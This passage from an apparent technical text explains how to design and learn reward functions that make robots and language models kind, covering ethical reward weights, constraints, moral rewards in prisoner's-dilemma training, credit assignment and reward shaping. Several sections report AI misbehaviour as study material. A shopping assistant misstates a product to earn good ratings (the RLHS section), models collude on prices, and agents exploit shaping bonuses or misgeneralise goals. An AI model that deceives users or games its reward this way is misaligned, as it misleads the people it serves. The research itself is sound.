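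If the robot measured every $b$ and $c$ accurately and in the same units, $\lambda = 1$ would be a sensible choice, because the robot would help exactly when the person gained more than the delivery lost. In practice the measurements are rough and the task reward changes. If the company starts to pay 5 per step for urgent parcels, the threshold for the same bag of shopping rises from 1/3 to 5/3, and a robot with $\lambda = 1$ drives past. Or suppose the robot finds someone who has fallen, and staying until the ambulance comes takes 60 steps. Its sensors detect only visible distress, so it measures the benefit as 30 and will stay only if $\lambda$ is above 2. A doormat that takes one step to straighten and has a measured benefit of 0.6 has a threshold of about 1.7, so any weight that makes the robot stay with the injured person also makes it stop to straighten doormats.

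A very large weight can stop the robot from doing its task. On a busy street there may always be somebody who would gain 0.2 if the robot held a door open. With $\lambda = 10$, each step of holding doors earns 2 and each step of delivery earns 1, so the robot keeps holding doors and never delivers a parcel.

### Computing the weight

Some designers calculate a sufficient weight instead of guessing one. In *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical Environments*, Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar (2021) do this with a method they call ethical embedding. It starts from three reward functions. $R_0$ is the reward for the task, $R_N$ is negative when the agent breaks a norm, and $R_E$ is positive when the agent performs a praiseworthy act. $R_N$ and $R_E$ are otherwise zero.

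A policy is ethical, by their definition, if it achieves the highest possible expected total of $R_N$ and also the highest possible expected total of $R_E$. An ethical-optimal policy earns the most task reward of all the ethical policies. The problem is to find a weight $w$ such that every policy that is optimal for the single reward

$$R_0 + w\,(R_N + R_E)$$

is ethical-optimal. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues prove that such a weight always exists if the environment is finite and at least one ethical policy exists. The proof works by elimination. An unethical policy may earn more task reward than the best ethical one, but it earns less ethical reward, so a large enough $w$ makes it worse overall. If it gains 4 on the task and loses 0.5 on ethics, any $w$ above 8 rules it out. A finite environment has a finite number of deterministic policies, so one of them needs the largest weight, and anything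 above that weight rules out all the unethical ones.

Their algorithm finds the weight in three steps:

1. It computes the policies that are optimal for at least one positive value of $w$. These form part of what mathematicians call the convex hull.
2. It picks out those with the highest total of $R_N$ and $R_E$.
3. It finds a $w$ at which these policies beat all the others from every state.

They demonstrate the method on a small game in which rubbish blocks an agent's path. The agent earns 20 for reaching its destination and loses 1 for each step before that. It loses 10 ethical points if it throws the rubbish at another agent and gains 10 if it puts the rubbish in a bin, though discounting over the steps needed to reach the bin cuts that gain to 2.4.

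| What the agent does | Task value | Norms | Praise | Best when $w$ is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throws the rubbish at the other agent | 4.67 | −10 | 0 | below 0.24 |
| Clears its path without hitting anyone | 2.27 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 to 0.7 |
| Puts the rubbish in the bin | 0.59 | 0 | 2.4 | above 0.7 |

A designer who guessed $w = 0.5$ would get an agent that harms nobody but leaves the litter where it lands. The agent takes the litter to the bin only at a higher weight, and doing so reduces the task value by 87% compared with the careless policy. Increasing $w$ beyond 0.7 doesn't change the best policy. A small $w$ is still useful because a learning agent's estimates contain errors, and $w$ multiplies the errors in its estimate of the ethical return. With $w = 1{,}000$, an error of 0.01 in that estimate outweighs almost 10 points of task reward.

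Requiring the weight to work from every state can raise it considerably. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) applied the algorithm to a simulation in which the agent had an instruction to carry out, a reward for rescuing people and a penalty for pushing them. The minimum weight was 0.53 when every episode began in the same state, but 3.56 when the calculation covered all states. A weight that designers had tested only from the usual starting state could therefore fail if the agent reached an unusual one.

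The guarantee also requires that an ethical policy exist. Suppose the robot must never leave the pavement, and somebody's oranges have rolled into the road. Fetching them earns the most praise, but staying put breaks the fewest norms, so no policy does best on both and the theorem doesn't apply. It also doesn't apply if the robot can knock bags out of people's hands, because the robot would earn the most praise by causing spills and then clearing them up, but would score best on norms by causing none.

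Even where the guarantee holds, it may lead to more kindness than anyone wants. An ethical policy in this sense must perform as many praiseworthy acts as possible and do the task only when that doesn't interfere. The rubbish game has only one piece of rubbish, but on a street where someone could always use a little help, the computed weight produces the robot that holds doors all day.

### A floor on welfare

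A company might want the robot to help half the people it meets. In the earlier example of 1,000 steps and 50 people in difficulty, helping nobody earns 1,000, helping 25 people earns $975 + 75\lambda$, and helping everyone earns $950 + 150\lambda$. Helping nobody is best when $\lambda$ is below 1/3, and helping everyone is best when it is above 1/3. Helping 25 people ties with both at exactly 1/3 and is worse than one of them at every other weight. If it takes even one extra step, perhaps to ask who needs help most, no weight makes it best. *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* (2026) describes the general limit, which is that trying every fixed weight can only find policies on the convex hull.

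The designer can instead set a floor on welfare and let the agent maximise the task reward subject to it. If $B$ is the benefit people receive under the current policy and $d$ is the floor, the standard method trains the agent on $r_{\text{own}} + \mu\, r_{\text{other}}$ and adjusts the multiplier $\mu$ as it goes:

$$\mu \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \mu + \eta\,(d - B)\big)$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of each adjustment. The multiplier does the job of $\lambda$, but it rises when people get less than the floor and falls when they get more. With a floor of 75 and $\eta = 0.001$, starting from zero, the robot helps nobody on the first day and $\mu$ rises by 0.075. After five such days it reaches 0.375, which is above 1/3. If the robot has relearned its best policy by the next morning, it now helps everyone. People gain 150 that day and $\mu$ falls back to 0.3.

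The method has found the threshold without anyone calculating it. If the company later pays 5 per step for every parcel, $\mu$ will climb to 5/3 and the robot will start helping again. The method still has only one multiplier, though, so a robot that overrates doormats will use them to meet its quota. And if the floor is higher than the robot can reach, say 200 when only 150 is available, $\mu$ never stops rising.

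In this example the robot helps everyone one day and nobody the next, which meets the floor on average but leaves people who drop their shopping on the wrong day without help. A floor applied to each day separately would rule this out. *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* formalises the difference. One kind of objective averages the totals over many episodes and scores the average, while the other scores each episode and averages the scores. The two agree whenever the score is a weighted sum of the totals, but they can differ when it involves something like a floor. Designers can't tell them apart from a chart of average reward against average violations, so they have to look at how the results vary between episodes.

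Designers often set a limit on harm instead of a floor on welfare, using the same kind of multiplier. *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (2024), a systematic review, found that some systems add an ethical reward to the other rewards, while others only penalise unethical behaviour, an approach the review classes as constrained reinforcement learning. A limit on harm is easier to justify but isn't enough for kindness, because the original robot harms nobody when it drives past everyone in difficulty.

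### A strict order of priority

Designers can also rank the objectives instead of weighting them. The agent first finds the policies that do best on the top objective, then chooses among those by the second. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues define an ethical-optimal policy this way, with ethics first and the task second. They use their weight to make an ordinary learning algorithm follow this ranking.

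The ranking determines nearly every choice the robot makes, because the second objective matters only when policies tie on the first. If people's welfare comes first, the robot puts any small service to anyone ahead of delivering all the parcels. If the task comes first, it helps only when helping doesn't set the task back. It would give away a theatre ticket it couldn't use, but would never stop to help someone with their shopping.

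Targets make the order less extreme. The robot might first have to avoid harming anyone, then complete 950 steps of delivery, and then do as much good as it can with the rest of its 1,000 steps. This leaves it enough time to help all 50 people, and a higher reward for urgent parcels wouldn't make it help fewer. Unlike a hard constraint, a target high in the order still works when the agent can't reach it, because the agent gets as close as it can. But a strict order allows no exceptions. If staying with an injured person would leave the robot one step short of 950, it drives on, however badly hurt the person is. With a weighted sum, a large enough benefit would change its decision.

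### Moral rewards for a language model

Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, tested several such rewards by training Gemma2-2b-it, a small open language model with about 2 billion parameters, on the iterated prisoner's dilemma. In this game, two players repeatedly choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets nothing. Whatever the opponent does, cooperating lowers a player's own points by 1 and raises the opponent's by 3, so a single round has the same numbers as the robot's decision about the shopping.

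The researchers compared four rewards:

- The game reward is the model's own points.
- The utilitarian reward is the sum of both players' points, which amounts to $\lambda = 1$.
- The deontological reward is based on a rule: the model loses 3 if it defects against an opponent who cooperated in the previous round, and otherwise gets 0.
- The combined reward is the model's own points minus the same penalty. Since defecting gains only 1 point in the current round, a penalty of 3 is well above what it takes to deter it.

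In every case the model also lost 6 points for any answer other than the two permitted moves. The prompt called the moves only "action1" and "action2", so that the model couldn't just recall what people write about the prisoner's dilemma. It also asked for the highest-scoring move, even when the reward was moral.

Against an opponent that copied its last move, the model learned to defect when trained on the game reward and to cooperate when trained on the utilitarian reward. With the deontological reward, it almost never defected against a cooperator. It also learned to cooperate more in general, although the rule applied only to how it treated cooperators. With the combined reward, it followed the rule but cooperated and defected about equally often overall. When two models trained against each other, those with the utilitarian and combined rewards defected slightly more.

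Tennant and colleagues then tried to undo selfish training. They trained the model on the game reward for 500 episodes, then on one of the purely moral rewards for another 500. It became more cooperative, but not as much as models trained on the moral reward for all 1,000. The shorter moral training may account for some of the difference. In later tests, the retrained models played much like those that had never had selfish training.

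Those tests used four other games and new names for the moves. Models with the deontological reward still almost never defected against a cooperator. The utilitarian model nearly always cooperated, whatever its opponent did and whatever the payoffs were. In one game, the players can only get the highest joint score by defecting, so this policy made the group worse off. An obvious explanation is that cooperating always raises the joint score by 2 in the training game, so the model could earn the full reward without using the payoffs. This looks like goal misgeneralisation, in which a model rewarded for welfare learned to cooperate regardless of its effect on welfare. Tennant and colleagues suggest something similar, but also consider that the model may have been unable to take its opponent's last move into account.

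The other games also closely resembled the first, with the same prompt format and two moves each. When the researchers swapped the meanings of "action1" and "action2" after training, the model's behaviour changed, so it had partly learned to favour particular words. *MoralReason* (2025) objects that the similarity between training and test makes it hard to establish that the moral lesson generalised, and that this kind of training ignores how the model reasons. Tennant and colleagues' model could not show any reasoning, because the prompt told it not to explain itself and its answers were limited to two tokens.

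### Training on calculated choices

Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, used no reward during training. They wrote down a utility function, calculated the best choices in economic games, and fine-tuned GPT-4o on those choices together with the reasoning behind them. One version followed *homo economicus*, who maximises its own payoff, and the other *homo moralis*, who also asks what would happen if everyone acted the same way. In its simplest form, the second utility is

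$$U = (1-\kappa)\,\pi(x, y) + \kappa\,\pi(x, x)$$

where $\pi(x, y)$ is the agent's own payoff when it plays $x$ and the other plays $y$, and $\kappa$ is the weight on morality. In the prisoner's dilemma above, such an agent cooperates if $\kappa$ exceeds 1/3, the familiar threshold. Its motive is different, though, because the other player's payoff doesn't appear in the formula. A delivery robot that never drops any shopping would gain nothing if everyone helped, so this utility would give it no reason to stop.

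Before the fine-tuning, GPT-4o cooperated too readily to fit either utility function and responded little to changes in the payoffs. The fine-tuned versions followed their utility functions more closely, including outside the training games. Both answered that a self-driving car should save the larger number of people. The selfish version's stated willingness to buy such a car fell if its own family might be at risk, while the moral version's answers stayed the same.

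Lu and colleagues also had the agents set prices for two competing firms. When the prompt gently encouraged collusion, all of them charged more than the competitive price. The original GPT-4o charged the most, close to what a monopolist would, and the moral version charged the least. When the prompt stressed competition, the moral version priced well below the competitive level. The moral version's customers would have done best in both cases, although the formula gives them no weight. GPT-4o's readiness to cooperate hurt customers because firms that cooperate on prices keep them high.

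### When being moral lowers the payoff

*When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita et al., 2025) measures how existing models handle this kind of conflict without extra training. Its test, MoralSim, puts a model into a repeated prisoner's dilemma or a public goods game, in which players decide how much to pay into a shared fund. Each game has a neutral version and three with a moral context. The moral choices are whether to honour a contract with a business partner or misreport earnings, protect users' privacy or violate it, and pay for cleaner production or pollute. The selfish option always pays better in the current round. The prompts set no explicit goal, so the model has to decide how much the payoff matters.

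The table gives the average level of cooperation in per cent. For the public goods game, this is the share of its money that the model contributed.

| Model | Neutral version | Moral context |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 32.8 | 76.3 |
| GPT-4o | 20.1 | 68.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34.0 | 55.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19.9 | 48.7 |
| o3-mini | 20.1 | 46.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17.8 | 30.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 5.6 | 22.7 |
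| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.7 | 15.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.0 | 7.9 |

Every model cooperated more when the game had a moral context, but none cooperated every time. The scores varied little when Backmann and colleagues reworded the prompts for two of the models. All nine models date from May 2025 or earlier, so the figures may not hold for newer models.

A high score does not necessarily show concern for others. GPT-4o-mini scored highest, but it also cooperated in a third of the neutral cases, where only the payoffs were at stake, so some of its cooperation may reflect inattention to the payoffs. It seems clear that no fixed weight on the other player's payoff describes these models, because GPT-4o's cooperation more than tripled when the moral context was added to the same games.

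Most models behaved best towards the business partner and worst towards users whose privacy was at stake. Backmann and colleagues suggest this is because the other player was a partner in the first case and a competitor in the second. The result would also fit a model that gives some weight to the other player and little to anyone outside the game.

In some runs, a payoff below a set level ended the simulation early. All nine models cooperated less in these runs, and those that still cooperated often fell below that level. In rounds where the model could fall below it, GPT-4o-mini stayed above it only 52% of the time in the moral contexts, while Qwen3, the least cooperative model, always stayed above it.

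## Learning from sparse and delayed feedback

With $\lambda = 0.5$, the delivery robot counts a benefit of 3 as 1.5, which is more than the 1 it loses by stopping. Helping is therefore the best policy, but the robot has to learn this from experience. The benefit may arrive long after the help, it may go unrecorded, or the robot may rarely try helping. Any of these can keep the robot from learning to help, even though its reward function is correct.

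### When the benefit arrives late

Suppose the benefit enters the robot's reward $k$ steps after it helps. With $\gamma = 0.95$, helping is worth $1.5 \times 0.95^k$ and driving on is worth 1. Helping is worth 1.05 at a delay of 7 steps and 0.995 at 8, so the robot should help only if the benefit arrives within 7 steps. *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (2026), a survey, calls $1/(1-\gamma)$ the effective horizon, the delay at which a reward has shrunk to about 37% of its value. Here that is 20 steps, but the robot stops helping at a delay of 8 because even an immediate benefit is worth only 1.5 times as much as driving on.

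Raising $\gamma$ to 0.99 extends the limit to 40 steps, and 0.999 extends it to 405. If each step lasts a second, a thank-you that comes a week later is 604,800 steps late, so $\gamma$ would have to be at least 0.99999933.

A $\gamma$ that close to 1 also makes the return noisier, because it includes everything else that happens in the meantime. Suppose a delivery takes 1,000 steps, there is no discounting, and traffic makes each step's reward vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.5. The total then has a standard deviation of about 16, while one act of help raises it by 0.5. The robot would need about 8,000 deliveries with the help and 8,000 without for the difference in average return to be twice its standard error. If it could compare only the ten steps around the help, 80 of each would be enough. Working out which actions produced a reward is called credit assignment, and long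 delays make it slow even when they don't change which policy is best.

### When nobody records the benefit

Most people whose shopping the robot picks up will leave without giving it feedback. If the software records each missing report as zero and a fraction $p$ of the people helped report back, the robot's estimate for helping settles at $1.5p$, which exceeds 1 only when $p$ is above two thirds. If half of them report back, the estimate is 0.75 and the robot learns to drive past, although everyone it helped gained 3.

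The simple fix is to update the estimate only when a report arrives. The estimate then averages only the reported benefits and settles at 1.5 for any $p$ above zero. Learning is slower, because if one person in ten reports, the robot has to help ten times as many people to collect the same amount of evidence.

This works only if the people who report are a random sample. Suppose half of the people gain 6 and the other half, who would rather have managed alone, gain nothing. The true average is 3. If 80% of the pleased people report and 20% of the others do, the reported average is 4.8. If the percentages are reversed, because satisfied people tend to leave without reporting while the rest complain, the reported average is 1.2. Half of that is 0.6, so the robot stops helping.

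A designer who knew these percentages could correct for them by giving more weight to reports that were less likely to arrive, but usually nobody knows them. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Missingness-Aware Policies in MDPs* (2026) instead recovers information about missing rewards from what happens next. This requires different rewards to lead to sufficiently different next states. The robot can learn something if people who wanted its help walk on and people who didn't want it stop to repack their bags, but not if everyone walks on in the same way.

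### When the agent rarely tries the kind act

Suppose a user asks a language model to improve an email to their landlord and mentions in passing that they haven't slept for days. The model asks about the lack of sleep in 1% of its replies, and we will assume that asking is kind. Whether training makes the model ask more often depends on how the algorithm compares replies.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), one of the two algorithms used in RLVER, comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which applied it to a model that solves mathematics problems. The model writes a group of $G$ replies to the same message, the reward function scores each one, and the algorithm calculates

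$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

The advantage $A_i$ measures how far reply $i$'s reward is above or below its group's. Training makes replies with positive advantages more probable and those with negative advantages less probable. As Lambert explains, the advantage depends only on how a reply compares with the other replies to the same message. If all the replies earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the reward, even if every reply was bad.

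Suppose a reply earns 1 if it asks about the sleep and 0 otherwise, and 1% of replies ask. A group of 8 then contains at least one such reply with probability $1 - 0.99^8$, or about 7.7%. In the other 92.3% of groups, every reply earns 0, so the group gives no learning signal. *Stable-MM-R1* (2026) gives the general probability of identical rewards as $p^G + (1-p)^G$, where $p$ is the chance that a reply earns 1 and $G$ is the group size. *DeepSeekMath* drew 64 samples for each question, which would raise the chance of at least one such reply to 47% but require generating eight times as many replies.

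A larger kindness weight doesn't solve this problem. Suppose that in a group of eight simulated encounters, the robot drives on seven times, earning 1 each time, and helps once, earning 1.5. Helping has an advantage of 2.65. Raising the weight to $\lambda = 5$ would increase the reward for helping to 15, but dividing by the standard deviation cancels the increase, so the advantage is still 2.65. The weight matters when the task reward also varies within the group, but it has no effect on a group in which the robot never helps.

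The 7.7% figure is also optimistic, because it assumes that the model has the same 1% chance of asking the kind question for every message. If it instead asks the question half the time for one message in fifty and never for the rest, the average is still 1%, but only 2% of groups contain both replies that ask it and replies that don't. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) proves that differences between prompts can only increase the share of groups that carry no signal. In 800 groups of four replies to mathematics problems, it found that 69% carried none.

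The same paper also tried comparing each reward with a fixed reference instead of the group's average, so that a group of four failures counts as evidence against all four. Accuracy was 73.8% with this rule and 28.4% with the ordinary comparison. With groups of eight the gap shrank to 85.8% against 81.7%, so the change matters mainly when groups are small. These results come from mathematics, where answers are definitely right or wrong. If a reward model instead gives each reply a graded kindness score, ties are rare and nearly every group carries some signal. But when none of the replies asks about the sleep, that signal will be about something else, such as tone.

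Groups can also become too uniform during training to be useful. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) describes GRPO training with only 30 prompts, each used about 80 times. The model did not learn until the researchers enlarged the set. They suggest that the responses within most groups had come to earn identical rewards, so a few prompts dominated the updates, but they did not measure how often this happened.

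*On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) presents this as an advantage, since the algorithm automatically concentrates on prompts at the edge of what the model can do. According to *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026), the signal is strongest when half of the replies succeed. This is sensible for mathematics, but when the goal is kindness, training concentrates on situations in which the model is already kind about half the time and neglects those in which it never is.

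Designers can work around this by making kind replies more common before reinforcement learning starts, for instance by fine-tuning the model on examples of them. If the share of kind replies rises from 1% to 10%, the chance that a group of 8 includes at least one kind reply rises from 7.7% to 57%. An easier judge, such as RLVER's standard simulated user, may help in the same way.

### Passing credit back to earlier steps

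With a value function, an algorithm can reinforce an action before its reward arrives. After each step, the algorithm moves its estimate of the current state's value towards $r + \gamma v(s')$, the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next state. Suppose a shopper who benefits from the robot's help smiles immediately, but the benefit enters the reward five steps later. After enough repetitions, the algorithm assigns a high value to the smile and can reinforce the help as soon as the shopper smiles. The later benefit is still discounted, so at $\gamma = 0.95$ a benefit that arrives after 8 steps is still not worth stopping for.

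PPO, the other algorithm used in RLVER, trains a value function alongside the language model. *DeepSeekMath* dropped the value function partly to save memory, because it is usually another network about the same size as the language model. The reward model also usually scores only the last token (a word or part of a word) of a reply, which makes it hard to learn an accurate value for every earlier token. In its basic form, GRPO gives every token in a reply the same advantage, so if a reply contains one kind sentence and one thoughtless one, training makes both more probable or both less probable.

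Another approach is to divide a final reward among the steps that led to it. *RUDDER* (2018) trains a network to predict the return of the whole episode and credits each step with the change it makes to the prediction. Suppose the network predicts that a robot's deliveries for the day will bring people a benefit of 60. If the prediction rises to 63 when the robot picks up somebody's shopping, the robot immediately receives a reward of 3. In a test with artificial delays, Q-learning, a standard method that learns the value of each action, needed almost six times as much training when the delay rose from 10 to 35. *RUDDER* needed about the same amount at both delays, and at a delay of 35 it needed about a hundredth as much as Q-learning.

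*Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes two other ways to divide the return. One gives each step an equal share, so over many episodes, actions that are common on good days get more credit. The other fits a reward to each state-action pair so that the rewards in each episode add up as closely as possible to the reported total. If days with one act of help always bring people a total of 3 and days with two bring 6, the fitted reward for helping is 3.

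These methods infer causes from patterns, which can be ambiguous. If the robot always beeps before it picks something up, the totals can't show whether people benefited from the help or the beep. The fit could assign 1.5 to each, which would give the robot a reason to beep at people who don't need help. If the robot sometimes helped without beeping, the method could separate the two effects.

### Scoring the turns of a conversation

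The result of a long conversation depends on many replies, and a single score at the end does not show which of them helped. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) observes that this makes credit assignment harder as interactions get longer. Much recent work therefore assigns credit turn by turn.

*From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey, covers several of these methods. Turn-PPO treats each complete reply as a single action, so the value function has to estimate values for a few turns instead of thousands of tokens. SWEET-RL trains a critic, a network that judges the agent's choices, and gives it information the agent doesn't have, which in a simulated conversation could include what the user really wants. TARL has another language model score each turn, which is useful when nothing else can check whether the turn went well. A fourth method,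 ITPO, derives the credit for each turn without training a turn-level critic. In settings such as tutoring and recommendation, it was competitive with methods that do train one and used a fraction of the compute.

*VETTA* (2026) learns values for turns, which help identify the reply that improved the outcome, and for tokens, which help identify the choices within that reply that mattered. One small critic, built from the model's early layers, estimates both, which avoids much of the computational burden that led *DeepSeekMath* to abandon value functions. *Proximity-Based Multi-Turn Optimization* (2026) strengthens the update when a group of attempts contains a rare success and weakens it when almost all of them succeed. It also pools experience from similar situations, because an agent seldom meets exactly the same situation twice. Both papers report better agents, though the second tested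 only models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters.

It is uncertain how much of this carries over to kindness. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* notes that researchers still evaluate such methods mostly by whether the agent finished its task. A judge that scores each turn also has to estimate effects that haven't happened yet. If a model asks an uncomfortable question, the user may seem worse off for a turn or two and better off by the end, so rewarding immediate comfort will train the model not to ask such questions.

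### Paying to find out

When feedback is missing, a robot can also ask, "Was that useful?" Asking takes time and will annoy some people, so the robot has to learn when it is worthwhile. *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) introduced a formal description of such problems. The environment produces a reward at every step, but a separate process, the monitor, determines whether the agent can see it. The agent can affect the monitor through its actions, such as asking an expert or switching on a sensor.

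In this framework, a reward counts even when the agent can't see it. If a supervisor leaves the room, the agent stops seeing rewards, but it should keep doing whatever the supervisor would have rewarded, because the task hasn't changed. A recorded zero, by contrast, means that the action was worth nothing.

Suppose the robot assigns equal probability to people gaining 3 from its help and gaining nothing. Helping has an expected value of 0.75, so the robot drives on and never learns which is true. To find out, it has to spend one step helping and another asking. Those two steps lose 2 and bring an expected 0.75, a net loss of 1.25. If the robot learns that people gain 3, every later encounter is worth an extra 0.5. The chance of that is one half, so the expected gain per encounter is 0.25. Asking is therefore worthwhile if the robot expects to meet more than five more people in the same situation,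 assuming that one answer settles the question.

*Beyond Optimism* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) shows that standard exploration methods can fail when an agent can't always see its rewards. Many algorithms start with high estimates for actions they haven't tried, and lower them when the rewards turn out to be smaller. In the paper's example, an agent stands in a corridor with a small coin nearby at one end and a large coin at the other. It can see what a coin is worth only if it first takes a penalty to press a button. An optimistic agent starts with equally high estimates for both coins, so it goes to the nearer one without pressing the button. Because it sees no reward, its estimate stays high and it makes the same choice forever, even if it can see plenty of rewards elsewhere in the corridor.

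Their solution separates exploring from collecting reward. The agent counts how often it has taken each action in each state, including the actions that make rewards visible. When the least-tried combination of state and action has fallen too far behind, the agent goes to that state and takes that action, even if this looks like a bad move. Otherwise it takes the best action it knows. They prove that the agent eventually learns the best policy if it can reach every state, every reward is visible under some circumstances, and the monitor never shows a false reward. People may break the last condition by politely thanking the robot for help they didn't want.

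Some benefits are never visible to the agent. Kazemipour, Taylor and Bowling (2025), in *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, have the agent assume the worst about these, and prove that it converges to the best policy under that assumption. In their example, one path leads to gold, another to a snake, and the result of a third always stays hidden. The agent avoids the third path even if it leads to treasure. This caution would be useful if the hidden result might be an injury, but it would also stop a robot from pushing a lost wallet through its owner's letterbox if the robot could never learn whether the owner was glad to have it back.

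A less cautious agent can guess hidden rewards from visible ones. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (Mohammedalamen and Bowling, 2026) uses function approximation (neural networks are the usual example) to apply what an agent learned in monitored situations to unmonitored ones. A robot that people have often thanked for picking up dropped change could then help when nobody is there to give feedback, but it might also pick up the coins in front of a street musician.

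### Bonuses that leave the best policy unchanged

Designers often add small extra rewards for progress, a practice called reward shaping. If helping takes many steps, the robot could earn a small reward for each item it picks up instead of only when the bag is full. But it may then learn to pursue the extra rewards at the expense of the goal.

In the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) illustrates how adding rewards for progress can teach the wrong behavior. A cyclist loses 1 per move and gains 100 at a goal. Suppose a designer adds 3 for every move towards the goal. Moving forward now earns 2 and moving back loses 1, so the cyclist can go back and forth forever, gaining 1 each time. Klassen also quotes an experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) in which a simulated bicycle, rewarded for driving towards its goal but not penalized for driving away,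 rode in circles around its starting point.

Bonuses can avoid this if they take back as much for moving away as they give for moving closer. Let $\Phi$ (phi), the potential, be any function that assigns a number to each state, and let the bonus for going from state $s$ to state $s'$ be

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, prove that adding such a bonus never changes which policies are optimal. To see why, add up the discounted bonuses along any path $s_0, s_1, s_2, \dots$:

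$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = -\Phi(s_0)$$

The potential of each state after the first appears twice in the sum, added on the step that enters the state and subtracted on the step that leaves it. Both terms have the same discount, so they cancel, and only the starting state's term is left. Every policy's return therefore changes by the same amount, $-\Phi(s_0)$, and their order stays the same. This holds if the potential is bounded and $\gamma$ is below 1 or, for episodes without discounting, if the potential is zero at the end.

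The same result holds for individual actions. The best achievable return after action $a$ in state $s$ satisfies

$$q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[R + \gamma \max_{a'} q^*(s',a')\big]$$

Klassen's slides subtract $\Phi(s)$ from both sides, then add and subtract $\gamma\,\Phi(s')$ inside the brackets. This gives

$$q^*(s,a) - \Phi(s) = \mathbb{E}\big[R + F(s,s') + \gamma \max_{a'}\big(q^*(s',a') - \Phi(s')\big)\big]$$

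which is the original equation with $R + F$ as the reward and $q^* - \Phi$ as the value. Shaping lowers the value of every action in a state by the same $\Phi(s)$, so the best action remains the best.

Ng and colleagues also prove that any other kind of bonus may lead to a worse policy unless the designer knows more about the environment. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proves that for several common algorithms, shaping has the same effect on learning as starting with estimates based on the potential. The bonus therefore acts as a first guess that helps if it is good, and experience eventually corrects it.

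The theorem implies that a bonus of this form cannot make helping the better choice for a robot that has only its task reward, though it may lead the robot to try helping earlier and more often. Suppose $\gamma = 0.95$ and the potential is $-3$ while somebody's shopping is on the ground and 0 otherwise. Helping earns an immediate bonus of 3. Driving on leaves the potential at $-3$, so the bonus is $0.95 \times (-3) + 3 = 0.15$ at every step from then on, which also adds up to 3 after discounting. The return is $3 + 19 = 22$ for helping and $20 + 3 = 23$ for driving on. Driving on is still better by exactly 1, as it was without the bonus and would be with any potential.

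This looks inconsistent with the earlier finding that the robot will help if its reward includes the change in a person's welfare, $W(s') - W(s)$. The two rewards differ by a factor of $\gamma$:

$$\lambda\big(W(s') - W(s)\big) = \lambda\big(\gamma\,W(s') - W(s)\big) + (1-\gamma)\,\lambda\,W(s')$$

The first term on the right is a potential-based bonus, which does not change the best policy. The second is a small reward at every step for how well the person is doing. This second term makes the robot kind, and it adds up to a significant amount because a person the robot doesn't help stays badly off for many steps.

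Designers can therefore use an other-regarding reward to make kindness worthwhile and a potential to make it easier to learn. In RLVER, for example, a designer could reward the model for the change in the user's emotion score at each turn, without discounting, instead of for the final score. The changes add up to the final score minus the starting score, so the best policy for a given user would be the same, but the model would learn sooner which replies had helped. Any flaws in the score would still affect what the model learns.

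A bonus for each kind act is not potential-based, and earlier calculations showed that it can give the robot an incentive to knock bags out of people's hands. With the potential above, knocking a bag down gives a bonus of $-2.85$. Picking the shopping up on the next step gives 3, which discounting reduces to 2.85, so the bonuses cancel and the robot has lost time.

### Judging a reply after its simulated consequences

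The methods so far assume that someone eventually learns the outcome. In ordinary RLHF, people rate a reply as soon as they have read it, so they have to guess its consequences. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that this rewards a model for making people too optimistic. For example, a shopping assistant gets a good rating for falsely saying that a television has the resolution a customer needs, because the customer discovers the truth only after buying it.

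Waiting for real consequences would be slow, and it would expose people to bad advice. Liang and colleagues therefore simulate them:

1. The assistant answers a simulated customer's questions about three products.
2. The customer decides which product to buy, if any.
3. Another language model, the world model, simulates what happens next, such as whether the purchase meets the customer's requirement.
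4. The customer compares two such experiences and chooses the better one, and these choices train the assistant.

The world model can make mistakes, but it predicts the outcome without taking the assistant's claims into account. The assistant therefore can't improve the predicted outcome of a bad purchase by describing the product more favourably. Liang and colleagues also calculate how far the evaluator must look ahead. If they see $N$ steps of consequences, the part they miss can change the comparison between two replies by at most

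$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}\,(r_{\max} - r_{\min})}{1-\gamma}$$

where $r_{\max}$ and $r_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest possible rewards. With $\gamma = 0.95$ and rewards between 0 and 1, this limit is 19 when the evaluator sees no later steps, and about 0.11 after 100.

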